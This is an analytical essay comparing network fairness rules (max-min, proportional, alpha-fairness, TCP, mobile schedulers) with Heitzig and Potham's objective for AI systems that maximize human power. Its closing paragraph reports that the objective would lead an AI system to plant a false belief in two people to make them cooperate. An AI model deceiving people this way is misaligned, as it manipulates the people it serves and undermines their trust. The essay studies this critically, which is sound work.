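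Cost fairness lets customers who pay more cause more congestion, so it is not egalitarian. Briscoe defended this as the kind of fairness that people grudgingly accept in a market, and wanted smaller communities to be free to choose other rules. For example, a university could share its allowance equally among its students, although its size would still depend on what the university paid.

Briscoe's objection to max-min fairness itself was narrower. According to a result by the mathematician Frank Kelly, people who were accountable for the congestion they caused would choose max-min fair rates only if they all valued data rate identically and valued a very low rate almost as much as a very high one. But Briscoe allowed that the rule could be meaningful for dividing something like utility among users, rather than rates among flows.

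### The defence of rough equality

Floyd and Allman (2008), in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, responded to Briscoe without trying to rebut him. They defended roughly equal flow rates for ordinary internet traffic, which gets no special treatment from routers and needs no permission to start. They did not think equal rates were optimal, but argued that the arrangement needs little infrastructure, had worked for 20 years, and gives everybody a reasonable chance of getting some capacity. The software on people's computers does most of the rate control by slowing down when packets go missing, so routers need no new machinery and internet providers need no new contracts with one another.

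They doubted that cost fairness would be easy to introduce, because it would need changes in routers, checks at both ends of each connection, and new economic arrangements between providers. They also argued that many people would reject its goal of maximizing total utility, particularly if utility is measured by willingness to pay. During congestion, users with more money could starve those with less.

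Floyd and Allman disagreed outright with Briscoe about whether fairness should take past use into account. Someone who keeps one connection open for ten hours may get the same speed as someone who is online for ten minutes, and so receive 60 times as much data, perhaps for about the same price. Floyd and Allman found that acceptable.

Floyd and Allman conceded much of the first loophole. Equal rates are hard to enforce, and nothing guarantees that users won't game the system. Engineers had not agreed on what counts as a flow. The web standard of the time told browsers to keep no more than two persistent connections to a server, while different versions of Windows XP allowed five or ten simultaneous peer-to-peer connections. Floyd and Allman relied on the fact that they knew of no reports of "intolerable unfairness". That is reasonable evidence that few people were exploiting the loophole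 badly in 2008, but it doesn't show what would happen if many did.

### Counting customers and devices

Internet providers and router designers have since made more use of units larger than the flow. *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System* (Bastian, Klieber and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that Comcast, a large US internet provider, finished installing in 2008. The system managed traffic by customer, whatever application the customer was using. As eWeek's *Comcast's Net-Neutral Future* explained, a customer whose use exceeded a threshold while the local equipment was nearly full moved to a lower priority. The customer regained normal priority after about 15 minutes of lower use. Opening more flows did not help, and the system considered only a short stretch of recent use. Comcast later stopped using it, according to a notice from the IETF, which publishes internet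 standards.

Home routers can use the device as the unit of sharing. *Piece of CAKE* (Høiland-Jørgensen, Täht and Morton, 2018) describes a queueing system that can share capacity first between devices and then between each device's flows. Sharing between devices had been the most requested feature of an earlier system. CAKE counts a device's active flows and divides the amount that each flow may send per turn by that number. If the ten people in the earlier example each used one device, the person with eleven flows would get 1/11 on each, and everybody would have 1 in total.

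CAKE's designers tested it with two sending computers, one with four flows and the other with two. When CAKE gave each flow an equal rate, the first computer got two thirds of the link. When it gave each sender an equal share, each computer got half, so the second computer's flows each ran twice as fast as the first's. CAKE can also equalize shares among receivers, or compromise between equal shares for senders and for receivers. By its formula, the compromise would give the first computer about 55% of the link in this test, so a device can still gain a little by having more flows. A person can also gain by using more devices.

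Brown, Kothari and colleagues suggest in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (2023) that competition between flows now rarely determines how much capacity each one gets. Providers limit customers to the speed they pay for, and most flows are short or, like video streams, need only a limited rate. In a month of speed-test data, 4,133 flows had enough measurements to analyse, and only 35 of those were neither on a mobile network nor limited by something other than competition. The team calls this initial evidence because speed tests can't show what would have happened if a flow had competed harder.

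Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) found that when services competed, the losing service got 72% of its max-min fair share on average, and as little as 16% against one popular file distribution service.

In *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2024) agree with Briscoe that equal shares for flows make no economic sense, since nobody buys internet access by the flow. They still value fair queueing, which one of them, Scott Shenker, helped to design in 1989, because it protects flows from one another. Their proposal keeps that protection but bases the shares on the access that customers and networks buy from one another. They acknowledge that shares proportional to fees would be inequitable and suggest that operators could set a minimum and a maximum. They tested the scheme only in simulations and a software prototype.

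### Judging new protocols by harm

Another response to the dispute was to drop equality as the test for new software. Companies keep introducing new congestion control algorithms, which decide how fast each sender transmits, and these may crowd out the old ones. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) proposes judging a new algorithm by how much it harms existing traffic. For a quantity such as speed, harm is the fraction lost when a competitor arrives, and for one such as delay, it is the increase divided by the new level.

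In their example, Alice's video call runs at 15 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds. When a roommate starts a large download, the call drops to 10 megabits per second and the delay rises to 50 milliseconds. The harm is 5/15 = 0.33 for speed and 10/50 = 0.2 for delay. A measure of how equally capacity is shared would miss the harm from delay, because delay is not a resource to divide.

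Harm also depends on which algorithm gets less. If an old and a new algorithm split a link 90 to 10, a common fairness index gives a score of 0.61 whichever one gets the 90. Ware and colleagues would object only if the old algorithm got the 10, since the people who chose the new one can switch back.

Ware and colleagues propose that a new algorithm should harm existing traffic no more than that traffic already harms itself, but the limit is hard to set. Allowing as much harm as the worst existing case would let rare, severe harm become normal. Allowing only as much harm as the old algorithm would do in the same role would preserve its defects. If large flows using the old algorithm take 75% of a link they share with small flows, for instance, small flows using the new one could never take more than 25%. Ware and colleagues prefer a symmetric limit, under which the small flow may harm the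 large one as much as the large one would have harmed it.

IETF guidance now includes part of this idea. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst) tells reviewers to consider whether a new algorithm could do more harm than earlier standard ones, and to count added delay and lost packets as well as unequal capacity, but it sets no numerical limit. *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric* (Islam, Hiorth and colleagues, 2022) points out that calculating harm takes more experimental data than calculating fairness.

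A newer version of the harm measure uses equal flow rates as its baseline again. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the harm that would occur if all long-running flows shared equally, so that tests with different numbers of flows are comparable. In the example with ten people, the nine single flows could use all 10 units alone but get 4.5 when the eleven other flows arrive, a harm of 55%. Equal sharing among 20 flows would also cause 55% harm, so the adjusted harm is zero. The measure compares algorithms rather than people, so it does not detect Briscoe's first loophole.

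### Overstating demand

Max-min fairness is much harder to exploit by lying about how much one needs. In the earlier example with four users on a link of capacity 20, the fourth user got 7 whether that user asked for 12 or for 100. Users who get all they need have nothing to gain from a lie. Under progressive filling, the other users' shares stop rising when the link is full. A larger claim would not have raised those shares, because they never reached the users' actual demands, and understating can only reduce them. The argument also covers networks with many links, provided that each flow has a fixed path.

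Senders also have no reason to flood the link, though they would if the router served packets in order of arrival. Brown and colleagues point out that a sender gets no extra capacity by sending more than its capped share.

A false claim can still hurt others. If the first of the four users asks for 5 but needs only 2, the shares change from 2, 4, 7 and 7 to 5, 4, 5.5 and 5.5, and the first user wastes three units. Fair queueing avoids this because it doesn't rely on users' claims.

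Dominant resource fairness, which equalizes the largest fraction that each user takes of any one resource, extends this protection to several resources. In the earlier cluster example, Ann and Ben each ran 20 tasks. Ann's took two thirds of the memory, and Ben's took two thirds of the 60 processors. Suppose a lie let Ann run more than 20 tasks. She would hold more than two thirds of the memory. The scheduler keeps the users' shares equal, so Ben would get more than two thirds of the processors, which is more than 40. Ann would also need more than 20 processors, one for each task. Together they would need more than the 60 available, so no lie can get Ann more than 20 tasks.

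Ann and Ben each do at least as well as they would with half of the cluster. Neither would want to swap allocations, because Ann could run only 5 tasks with Ben's 20 gigabytes of memory, and Ben could run only 10 with Ann's 20 processors.

These guarantees assume that each person has one account. If Ann opens a second account, three accounts share the cluster and memory runs out first. Ann's two accounts run about 27 tasks between them, and Ben runs about 13.

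The protection against lying can also fail when tasks are large and can't be divided. Suppose a machine has 10 gigabytes of memory, each of Ann's tasks needs 4, and each of Ben's needs 3. The scheduler starts with Ann and then always gives the next task to whoever holds less memory. If both tell the truth, Ann runs one task and Ben runs two. If Ann claims her tasks need 8 each, she gets 8 on her first turn, enough for two real tasks, and Ben gets nothing because only 2 gigabytes are left.

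Finally, when the rule equalizes what people achieve instead of what they hold, they can gain by understating how much they get out of a resource. In the earlier example, Ann got nine times as much as Ben out of an hour on a machine, so equalizing their results at 0.9 units left her only 6 minutes. If Ann falsely claims that an hour is worth only 1 unit to her, the scheduler gives each of them half an hour. Ann then actually gets 4.5 units, and Ben drops to 0.5.

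## What softer rules do network engineers use instead?

Equal airtime is one case of proportional fairness, a rule that engineers also apply to wired networks. Most mobile networks use some version of it, and ordinary internet traffic roughly follows a similar rule. These rules favour users who have little, but unlike leximin they also count how much other users lose.

### Proportional fairness

An allocation is proportionally fair if no feasible change would make the sum of users' percentage gains and losses positive. Each user's gain or loss is measured as a percentage of their current share. In symbols, x is proportionally fair if (y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0 for every feasible allocation y. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, prove that a network's proportionally fair allocation is also the one with the largest sum of the logarithms of users'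 shares.

Suppose again that one long flow crosses two links of capacity 1 and each link also carries one short flow. Max-min fairness gives all three flows ½. Cutting the long flow by 0.05 would reduce it by 10% and let each short flow grow by 10%, a net gain, so this allocation fails the test. If the long flow has ⅓ and each short flow has ⅔, the same cut reduces the long flow by 15% and lets each short flow grow by 7.5%. These changes cancel, so the allocation passes.

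The test also guarantees each of n users at least 1/n of what they could get alone. If somebody had less, giving that person everything would raise their share by more than (n − 1) × 100%, while the other n − 1 users could lose at most 100% each, so the allocation would fail the test. In the example, the long flow gets exactly this minimum.

### Congestion prices

Proportional fairness can emerge without a central computer, from senders who know only how congested their own path is. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that simple procedures for speeding up and slowing down settle at a proportionally fair allocation. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, describes how this works:

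1. Each link marks a proportion of the packets that cross it, and this proportion rises with the link's load.
2. Each sender raises its rate at a steady pace, set by a weight.
3. Each sender also lowers its rate in proportion to the number of marks it receives.

When the increases and decreases in a sender's rate balance, the rate settles at the sender's weight divided by the total marking level along the path. The marking level acts as a price for using a link, and the weight is the amount the sender spends.

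In the example with one long flow, suppose every sender has a weight of 0.01. The price of each link settles at 1.5%. Each short flow crosses one link, so it sends at 0.01/0.015 = ⅔. The long flow crosses two, so its total price is 3% and it sends at 0.01/0.03 = ⅓. Together these rates fill both links. If the price of each link were 1%, the short flows would send at 1 and the long flow at ½, which would overload the links and raise the price.

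The price need not involve money. Kelly shows that if people do pay it and each chooses the weight that is best for them, the network settles at the rates that maximize total utility minus the cost of congestion. This assumes that each person ignores their own effect on prices.

### A family of rules

Mo and Walrand introduced the formula for the alpha-fairness family. If x is a user's data rate, the operator chooses an alpha and maximizes the sum of x^(1−alpha)/(1−alpha) over all users, or the sum of log x if alpha is 1. Heitzig and Potham's objective for human power uses a closely related formula.

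Alpha sets how much more a small gain counts when it goes to someone who has less. A small gain for a user who has x counts in proportion to 1/x^alpha. If Ann has 1 and Ben has 2, a small gain for Ann counts the same as one for Ben when alpha is 0, twice as much when alpha is 1, four times as much when it is 2 and 1,024 times as much when it is 10. In the lecture slides *Fairness*, Virtamo describes alpha 2 as minimizing potential delay, because it minimizes the sum of 1/x over all flows, where 1/x is the time a flow needs to send one unit.

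Very large values of alpha lead to max-min fairness because losses to better-off users almost stop counting. Suppose a flow at rate 1 can gain only if ten flows at rate 1.5, each on a different link, lose the same amount. Max-min fairness requires this change. Under alpha-fairness, the ten losses together count 10/1.5^alpha times as much as the gain. This ratio is about 1.3 when alpha is 5, so the smaller flow stays at rate 1, and about 0.88 when alpha is 6, so its rate rises. Some value of alpha is high enough to justify the change, however many larger flows have to lose. Mo and Walrand's proof uses the same reasoning.

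On a single wired link, every alpha above 0 gives equal shares, because moving capacity from a larger flow to a smaller one always raises the sum. The choice of alpha matters when some users take more resources to serve than others. Suppose two stations share a radio channel, and one can send at 11 Mb/s and the other at 1 Mb/s.

| Alpha | Fast station | Slow station | Total | Slow station's share of time |
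|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 11 Mb/s | 0 Mb/s | 11 Mb/s | 0% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 5.5 Mb/s | 0.5 Mb/s | 6 Mb/s | 50% |
| 2 | 2.55 Mb/s | 0.77 Mb/s | 3.32 Mb/s | 77% |
| Infinity (max-min fairness) | 0.92 Mb/s | 0.92 Mb/s | 1.83 Mb/s | 92% |

For alpha above 0, alpha-fairness makes a sender's rate proportional to 1/t^(1/alpha), where t is the channel time it needs to send a megabit. Each station's rate is therefore proportional to its own top speed raised to the power 1/alpha. The slow station needs 11 times as much channel time per megabit as the fast one, so the fast station gets 11 times the slow station's rate when alpha is 1 and about 3.3 times when alpha is 2. The two rates become equal in the limit as alpha goes to infinity.

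Giving the slow station another 0.1 Mb/s takes 1.1 Mb/s from the fast one at any point in the table. Going from proportional to max-min fairness gives the slow station an extra 0.42 Mb/s and takes 4.58 Mb/s from the fast one.

### Mobile networks

A mobile base station decides many times a second which phones to serve. *TailO-RAN* (Longhi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) reports that most commercial schedulers are variants of proportional fairness. The scheduler divides the rate each phone could get right now by that phone's recent average rate, then serves the phone with the highest ratio. The division comes from the logarithm in proportional fairness, because a small increase in a phone's average rate adds less to the logarithm when that average is already large.

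If signals never change, the proportional-fair scheduler gives every phone equal time. Real signals fluctuate, and the scheduler gains by serving each phone when its signal is good for that phone. Suppose a near phone's possible rate is 20 half the time and 2 the other half, a distant phone's is 2 half the time and 0.2 the other half, and the two rates change independently. Taking turns regardless of the signal gives them averages of 5.5 and 0.55. The proportional-fair scheduler gives them 7.75 and 0.775, so both gain 41%.

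The usual reason for choosing proportional fairness, given in *Blockchain-based Proportional Fair Scheduling for Multi-Operator O-RAN* (2026), is that it still serves users with weak signals while keeping total throughput high. It cannot shut anyone out completely, because it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of users' rates, and *Adaptive determinantal scheduling with fairness in wireless networks* (2025) points out that this sum would be minus infinity if any user got nothing.

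Getting more than nothing may not be enough, however. Longhi and colleagues wanted factory cameras to send video sharp enough for software to track moving robots, which requires a minimum rate. They gave each camera an adjustable priority, set by a program. In tests on an emulated radio network, the cameras met their minimum rates 94.9% of the time, a 33% improvement over the standard scheduler.

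Proportional fairness also depends on what phones report about their own signals. Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, found that false reports could starve honest phones under this rule, while simple turn-taking kept shares equal.

### Ordinary internet traffic

On the wired internet, the sending computers largely determine how capacity is shared. In 1986, congestion on a link between two sites in Berkeley cut its speed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson then redesigned TCP's congestion control to prevent such collapses. Engineers only later worked out what kind of fairness the design produces.

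A TCP sender's window is the maximum number of packets it allows in transit at once. In Jacobson's version, the window W grows by about 1/W for each packet that arrives and halves when a packet is lost. If a small fraction p of packets is lost, growth and shrinkage balance when 1/W = p × W/2, so W = √(2/p). A loss rate of 2% gives a window of 10 packets, and 0.5% gives 20. The loss rate acts as the price, and the sending rate is proportional to 1/√p, so alpha is 2.

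TCP matches alpha 2 only approximately, because a sender's rate also depends on the round trip, the time a packet takes to arrive and be acknowledged. With 10 packets in transit, a sender with a 20-millisecond round trip sends 500 packets per second, and one with a 200-millisecond round trip sends 50. Kelly therefore describes TCP as a weighted version of alpha 2, with weights that favour short distances. He warns that this encourages companies to overuse short links and underuse long ones, since a sender that halves the distance can lose four times as many packets and keep the same rate.

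The bias is avoidable in principle. Mo and Walrand designed senders that each try to keep a fixed number of their own packets waiting in queues, which leads to proportional fairness. In their simulation of five connections of different lengths sharing one link, the fastest got 1.3 times the throughput of the slowest, compared with 3.1 times under TCP.

Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025), in *Contracts*, classify algorithms by the formula that links a sender's rate to the congestion it observes. Vegas sets its rate in proportion to 1/delay, which gives it an alpha of 1. Swift uses 1/delay², which gives it an alpha of roughly ½. Some algorithms have no such formula and can settle at arbitrarily unequal rates. *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) reports that flows using BBR, a newer algorithm, share a link unfairly with one another and with flows using Cubic, an older one. The internet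 as a whole therefore doesn't follow any single alpha.

Agarwal and colleagues also show why senders cannot easily get close to max-min fairness by themselves. With a high alpha, a sender's rate barely responds to congestion. This makes sharing fairer across several links and protects senders from errors in measuring congestion, but congestion then has to rise enormously to slow everyone down. If a link loses half its capacity, the loss rate has to rise fourfold under TCP. With alpha at 10, it would have to rise 1,024-fold, which would push a loss rate of 0.1% above 100%. Mo and Walrand did design senders that approximate max-min fairness, but they called the method "more of theoretical interest than practical".

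### The case for max-min fairness

Max-min fairness offers more predictable service than the softer rules where routers or a central program can enforce it. Every flow gets at least an equal share of the most crowded link on its path, because each flow has a bottleneck link where no other flow gets a higher rate. A user can therefore calculate a guaranteed rate without considering how many links the path has.

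The softer rules give no such assurance. Suppose a long flow crosses nine links of capacity 1, each with one short flow. Virtamo's formulas give the long flow 1/2 under max-min fairness, 1/4 when alpha is 2 and 1/10 under proportional fairness. Each additional busy link would reduce the last two shares further. If the long flow belongs to someone in a remote place, the softer rules give that person less capacity because of the distance.

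Max-min fairness also doesn't require the operator to know how much people benefit from a given rate. If everyone benefits in the same way, the max-min fair allocation is the same whether benefits rise steadily or level off quickly. An operator who wants the largest total benefit does need to know, because the right alpha is ½ if benefit grows with the square root of the rate and 1 if it grows with the logarithm. Max-min fairness loses this advantage if benefits differ between users, as Briscoe argued they do for text messages and video.

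A softer rule may also gain very little. *Controlling congestion on complex networks* (Buzna and Carvalho, 2017) simulated random networks with 2,000 nodes and 15,000 paths and found that proportional and max-min fairness carried similar amounts of traffic. But on a ring where one path used every link and all the others used two, proportional fairness approached the largest possible total as the ring grew, while max-min fairness carried less. The paths in the random networks were probably too similar in length for proportional fairness to gain much by slowing the longest ones.

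### Choosing alpha

Bertsimas and colleagues offer guidance on choosing alpha in their 2012 paper. They compare the worst-case loss in total utility with the worst-case loss to the least well-off person, measured against what that person would get under max-min fairness. For four parties who could each reach the same maximum alone, their formulas give these limits:

| Alpha | Largest loss in total | Largest loss to the worst-off |
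|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| Infinity | 36% | 0% |

A manager who wants to balance the loss in the total against the loss to the worst-off would choose an alpha of about 2, and one who accepts a 20% loss to the worst-off would choose about 3. For a manager who accepts a 20% loss in the total, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest about 1, based on a graph. But their formula gives a maximum loss of 25% at that value, and the loss stays within 20% only up to an alpha of about 0.6.

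They advise considering only values between about 0.5 and 2, or one of the extremes. Above 2, the limit on the total loss hardly changes, so the manager might as well protect the worst-off fully. Below 0.5, the manager might as well maximize the total.

They tested this on historical data for four airlines and about 4,000 flights a day, measuring each airline's utility as the delay it avoided compared with the existing system. On one stormy day in 2005, the schedule with the largest total saved 4,230 minutes, but one airline saved nothing. With alpha at 2, the total was 7.6% lower and every airline saved at least 930 minutes. Max-min fairness saved each airline 967.5 minutes, for a total 8.5% below the largest. When the researchers counted passengers' minutes instead, the losses grew to 27% with alpha at 2 and 31% under max-min fairness, because two of the airlines carried more passengers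 per flight.

Bertsimas and colleagues prefer worst-case limits to estimates from past data, partly because the airlines would argue over which days to include. But their limits are useful only for small groups, because at any fixed alpha above 0, both losses can approach 100% as the number of parties grows. An operator with thousands of users would have to rely on data about typical cases.

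## How close are proposed objectives for human power to leximin?

Heitzig and Potham's objective for AI systems belongs to the same family as the softer network rules. Its inequality-aversion parameter, ξ, sets how strongly the objective favours the least powerful people, and the objective approaches leximin as ξ grows. At any fixed ξ, though, small gains to enough people can still outweigh one person's loss, so how close the objective is to leximin also depends on the size of the population.

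### One person's power

The calculation starts with a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody could want to bring about. The AI system uses a model of human behaviour to estimate how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. Goals that take longer count for less, because each step of delay multiplies the estimate by a number below 1. Heitzig and Potham then raise each estimate c to a power ζ (zeta) above 1, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm:

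I = log₂(c₁^ζ + c₂^ζ + …)

With the suggested ζ of 2, a goal that the person would attain half of the time counts as a quarter of a goal. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 2 effective goals, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 4 × ¼ = 1 effective goal, or 0 bits.

More options can reduce a person's power, because people make mistakes. Suppose someone is nine times as likely to pick the option that serves their goal as any other single option. With 8 options, they pick the right one 9/16 of the time and have about 2.5 effective goals. With 100 options, they pick the right one 1/12 of the time and have about 0.7. An AI system maximizing this measure would offer this person about 8 options.

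### The group's power

The power of a group is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Each person contributes a term that shrinks as their power grows, and the group's power, P, rises as the sum of these terms falls. Suppose ξ is 1, Ann has 1 bit and Ben has 3. The terms are ½ and ⅛, so P is about 0.68. Raising Ben to 10 bits brings P to just under 1, and P stays below 1 however much more Ben gains while Ann has 1 bit. Raising Ann to 2 bits and leaving Ben at 3 brings P to about 1.4.

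The full objective also combines P across time and possible futures, with more parameters that favour steady and predictable power. Heitzig and Potham combine power across people first, then across time. P is therefore the same at every moment whether Ann always has 1 bit and Ben always has 3, or they take turns at 1 and 3. An alternative version in their appendix calculates each person's lifetime power first, and it ranks taking turns higher if ξ is large enough. Briscoe disagreed with Floyd and Allman over much the same question for internet users, whether to compare them moment by moment or over time.

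### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, which are conditions they set for any measure of group power. The measure must depend only on individuals' power, treat everybody alike, and rise whenever anyone's power rises. If a person has the same power under two options, how much power that is must not affect which option ranks higher. Adding an all-powerful person to the group must not change the measure. Together, these conditions mean the ranking depends on a sum with one term per person.

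An axiom called delay invariance limits which terms are possible. It requires the ranking of options to stay the same when everyone's chances of attaining their goals shrink by the same factor, which takes the same number of bits from everybody. A term satisfies the axiom only if it grows exponentially with a person's bits I, grows in proportion to them, or levels off as −2^(−ξI) does.

Heitzig and Potham offer two further axioms, either of which singles out the terms that level off. Inequality aversion requires that moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, raises the group's power. Limited trade-off requires that some loss to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for it.

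The axiom about all-powerful people already has the same effect, because the other two kinds of term have no upper limit. Anyone who wants to simply add up people's bits therefore has to reject all three axioms.

Inequality aversion is also a stronger requirement than it sounds when power is measured in bits. In the earlier example, when one bit moved from Ben to Ann, Ben lost 512 goals and Ann gained 2. The axiom requires that such a change raise the group's power.

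### The same formula as alpha-fairness

Let x = 2^I be a person's effective number of goals, so that the term 2^(−ξI) is x^(−ξ). Maximizing P means minimizing the sum of x^(−ξ), or equivalently maximizing the sum of x^(−ξ)/(−ξ). This is Mo and Walrand's formula for networks, the sum of x^(1−alpha)/(1−alpha), with alpha = 1 + ξ. At any single moment, an AI system that maximized P would distribute effective goals the way an alpha-fair network distributes data rates.

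The two formulas match because both have roots in welfare economics. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the predecessor of the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose a standard form of inequality aversion from that field. They note that this aversion is constant in absolute terms when power is measured in bits, and constant in relative terms when power is measured as a number of goals. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces the alpha-fair formula to the economist Atkinson, who used it to rank income distributions.

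As ξ approaches 0, alpha approaches 1 and the objective approaches proportional fairness, which here means adding up everyone's bits, because a person's bits are the logarithm of their number of goals. A ξ of 1 corresponds to an alpha of 2, which ordinary internet traffic roughly follows. As ξ grows without limit, the objective approaches leximin. Adding up goals instead of bits would require a ξ of −1, which the axioms exclude.

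Which values of alpha satisfy the inequality-aversion axiom therefore depends on the axiom's unit. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) points out that alpha-fairness always favours transfers from people with more to people with less. For transfers in goals, this holds for any alpha above 0, including proportional fairness (alpha = 1), but for transfers in bits it holds only for alpha above 1.

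There is also a well-known argument for an alpha of exactly 1. John Nash showed in 1950 that a few axioms about bargaining between two people lead to what engineers call proportional fairness. But *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* explains that the proof relies on a strong assumption that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Heitzig and Potham instead assume that a bit means the same for everyone. Their ranking has to stay the same only when everybody's chances shrink by a common factor, a weaker condition that many values of ξ meet.

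### How many people can outweigh one?

With a ξ of 1, the objective allows fairly ordinary trade-offs among people with many options. If Ann and Ben each have 100 options and Ann loses one, giving Ben two more makes up for it. If Ben has 200, he needs five more. Losses are much harder to make up for when the person losing options has few of them.

Suppose k + 1 people each have 1 bit of power, which is a choice between two goals, and one of them loses it. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains for the other k people can make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Before the change, each person's term is 1/2^ξ, so the terms add up to (k + 1)/2^ξ, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person who lost the choice contributes 1, and the others always contribute something above 0, however powerful they become. The sum therefore rises, which means the group's power falls.

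| ξ | Alpha | Number of others whose gains can never outweigh the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |
| 33 | 34 | about 8.6 billion |

The last figure is larger than the world's population. But with a ξ of 1, gains to two people are enough to outweigh one person's loss of choice. If three people have two options each, the group's power rises when one of them loses their choice and the other two get five options each, because the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4. With a million beneficiaries, a gain of about 0.0000015 bits each is enough to outweigh the same loss at a ξ of 1, and about 0.00015 bits each at a ξ of 10. Leximin ranks all of these changes as worse than leaving things alone.

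The result also depends on how much power the others already have. If they start with 10 bits each, the formula gives little weight to their further gains. Even at a ξ of 1, more than 512 of them would have to gain to outweigh one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. At a ξ of 4, it would take about a trillion. In a very unequal population, a moderate ξ can therefore protect the least powerful person nearly as well as leximin does.

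The protection is much weaker for small losses. If everyone starts with equal power and one person loses a tenth of a bit, gains to others cannot outweigh that loss as long as they go to at most 2^(ξ/10) − 1 people. Protecting that person against gains to everyone else alive would take a ξ of about 330.

*A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems* (2015) proves that an alpha-fair allocation in a network comes within a chosen tolerance of the max-min fair one once alpha is large enough. The required alpha grows with the logarithm of the number of users and doubles when the tolerance halves. Similarly, ξ has to rise by about 1 each time the number of people doubles to keep the loss at one bit.

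Very large values of ξ cause problems for ordinary computer arithmetic, as did the single-formula version of max-min fairness. At a ξ of 33, each extra bit divides a person's term by 8.6 billion, so someone with 2 bits more than the least powerful person contributes about 10⁻²⁰ times as much. If a program simply added up the terms, rounding would erase that contribution, and in practice the objective would be closer to maximin than leximin.

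Heitzig and Potham would also have the AI system choose at random, with higher-scoring options more likely, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. Their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and strict maximization might damage these. But random choice weakens the protection of the least powerful people when two options have similar scores.

For example, suppose ξ is 1 and the system makes only one choice. It can leave Ann and Ben with 1 bit each, or take away Ann's bit and raise Ben to 10. The terms add up to 1 in the first case and about 1.001 in the second. With the degree of randomness in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, the system would take away Ann's last choice almost half of the time. At a ξ of 10, the sums are about 0.002 and 1, and it would almost never do so.

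### Splitting resources between two people

Heitzig and Potham also studied how the AI system would split a resource between two people. An equal split is always best if each extra unit of the resource adds as many bits as the last one, or fewer. Their example of a resource that adds bits at a steady rate is money that people use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

Suppose there are 10 units, each worth one bit. An equal split gives Ann and Ben 5 bits each, or 32 goals each. Giving everything to Ann gives her 1,024 goals and leaves Ben with one. A rule that adds up goals would give Ann everything, since 1,025 is more than 64. A rule that adds up bits would rank the two equally, since the total is 10 either way. Any ξ above 0 favours the equal split.

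The objective can favor concentrating a resource if each unit adds many more bits than the one before. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people share one unit, an amount m is worth m² bits, and ξ is 1. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and the terms in the objective add up to 1.68. Giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0, and the terms add up to 1.5. The lower total is better, so the AI system concentrates the resource. With a slightly different curve relating resources to bits, it gives one person about 14% and the other 86%. Leximin would split the resource equally in both cases, so an objective with a ξ of 1 can depart from leximin even when there are only two people.

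These examples are quite sensitive to the numbers chosen. In the m² example, either raising ξ to 4 or dividing two units instead of one makes the equal split best again.

Heitzig and Potham also analyzed a more detailed model, in which the world has many yes-or-no features. Each feature is controlled by a different agent, who tosses a coin unless somebody spends one unit of resources on a particular choice. People's goals specify how some of the features should turn out. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI system would split an even number of units equally between the two people, although the curve from resources to bits of power has no simple shape. The result still holds if goals that specify more features count for less, or for more. But in all of these examples, both people are equally good at turning resources into power.

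### The case for a strong priority

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially because of the result about a person's last bit. They defend that result with the idea of minimal individual rights from social choice theory, which holds that each person should control some matters no matter how much others would gain by overriding that person's choices. Their main worry is that AI systems will disempower people, so they deliberately give very little weight to further gains for the most powerful. They add that ethicists have defended a duty to empower people with little power on several grounds, including consequences, duties and virtues.

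Maximizing total utility might give everything to one person who got far more utility out of resources than anybody else. Heitzig and Potham's measure also avoids this problem, because they build it from people's chances of attaining goals. These chances always lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can claim an unlimited benefit from a single goal.

The appeal to rights only partly fits the formula, though. A minimal right suggests a floor that nobody should fall below, but the formula has no floor. Only differences in bits affect the ranking, so the result about the last bit holds even when everybody starts with 10 bits and one person drops to 9. Also, when ξ is 1, gains to as few as two other people can outweigh the loss of someone's last bit.

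Anyone who wanted to guarantee each person a minimum level of power could add that as a separate constraint. Heitzig and Potham discuss using their measure to constrain an AI system that has some other task, but their constraint limits how much power the group can lose, not how much any one person can lose.

They also expect difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human. One difficulty is that the formula adds a term for each person, so the group's power falls with each newcomer who is not all-powerful. For example, at a ξ of 1, ten people with 3 bits each have a lower P than five such people.

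The objective could also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham describe a game in which two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal three quarters of the time. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds a third of the time and the other always succeeds. With correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other defects. Both cooperate if each expects the other to defect, so the AI system would give them both that false belief. The priority for the less powerful is not the only cause, because a rule that added up the two people's chances of success would also favour the lie (1½ against 1⅓).

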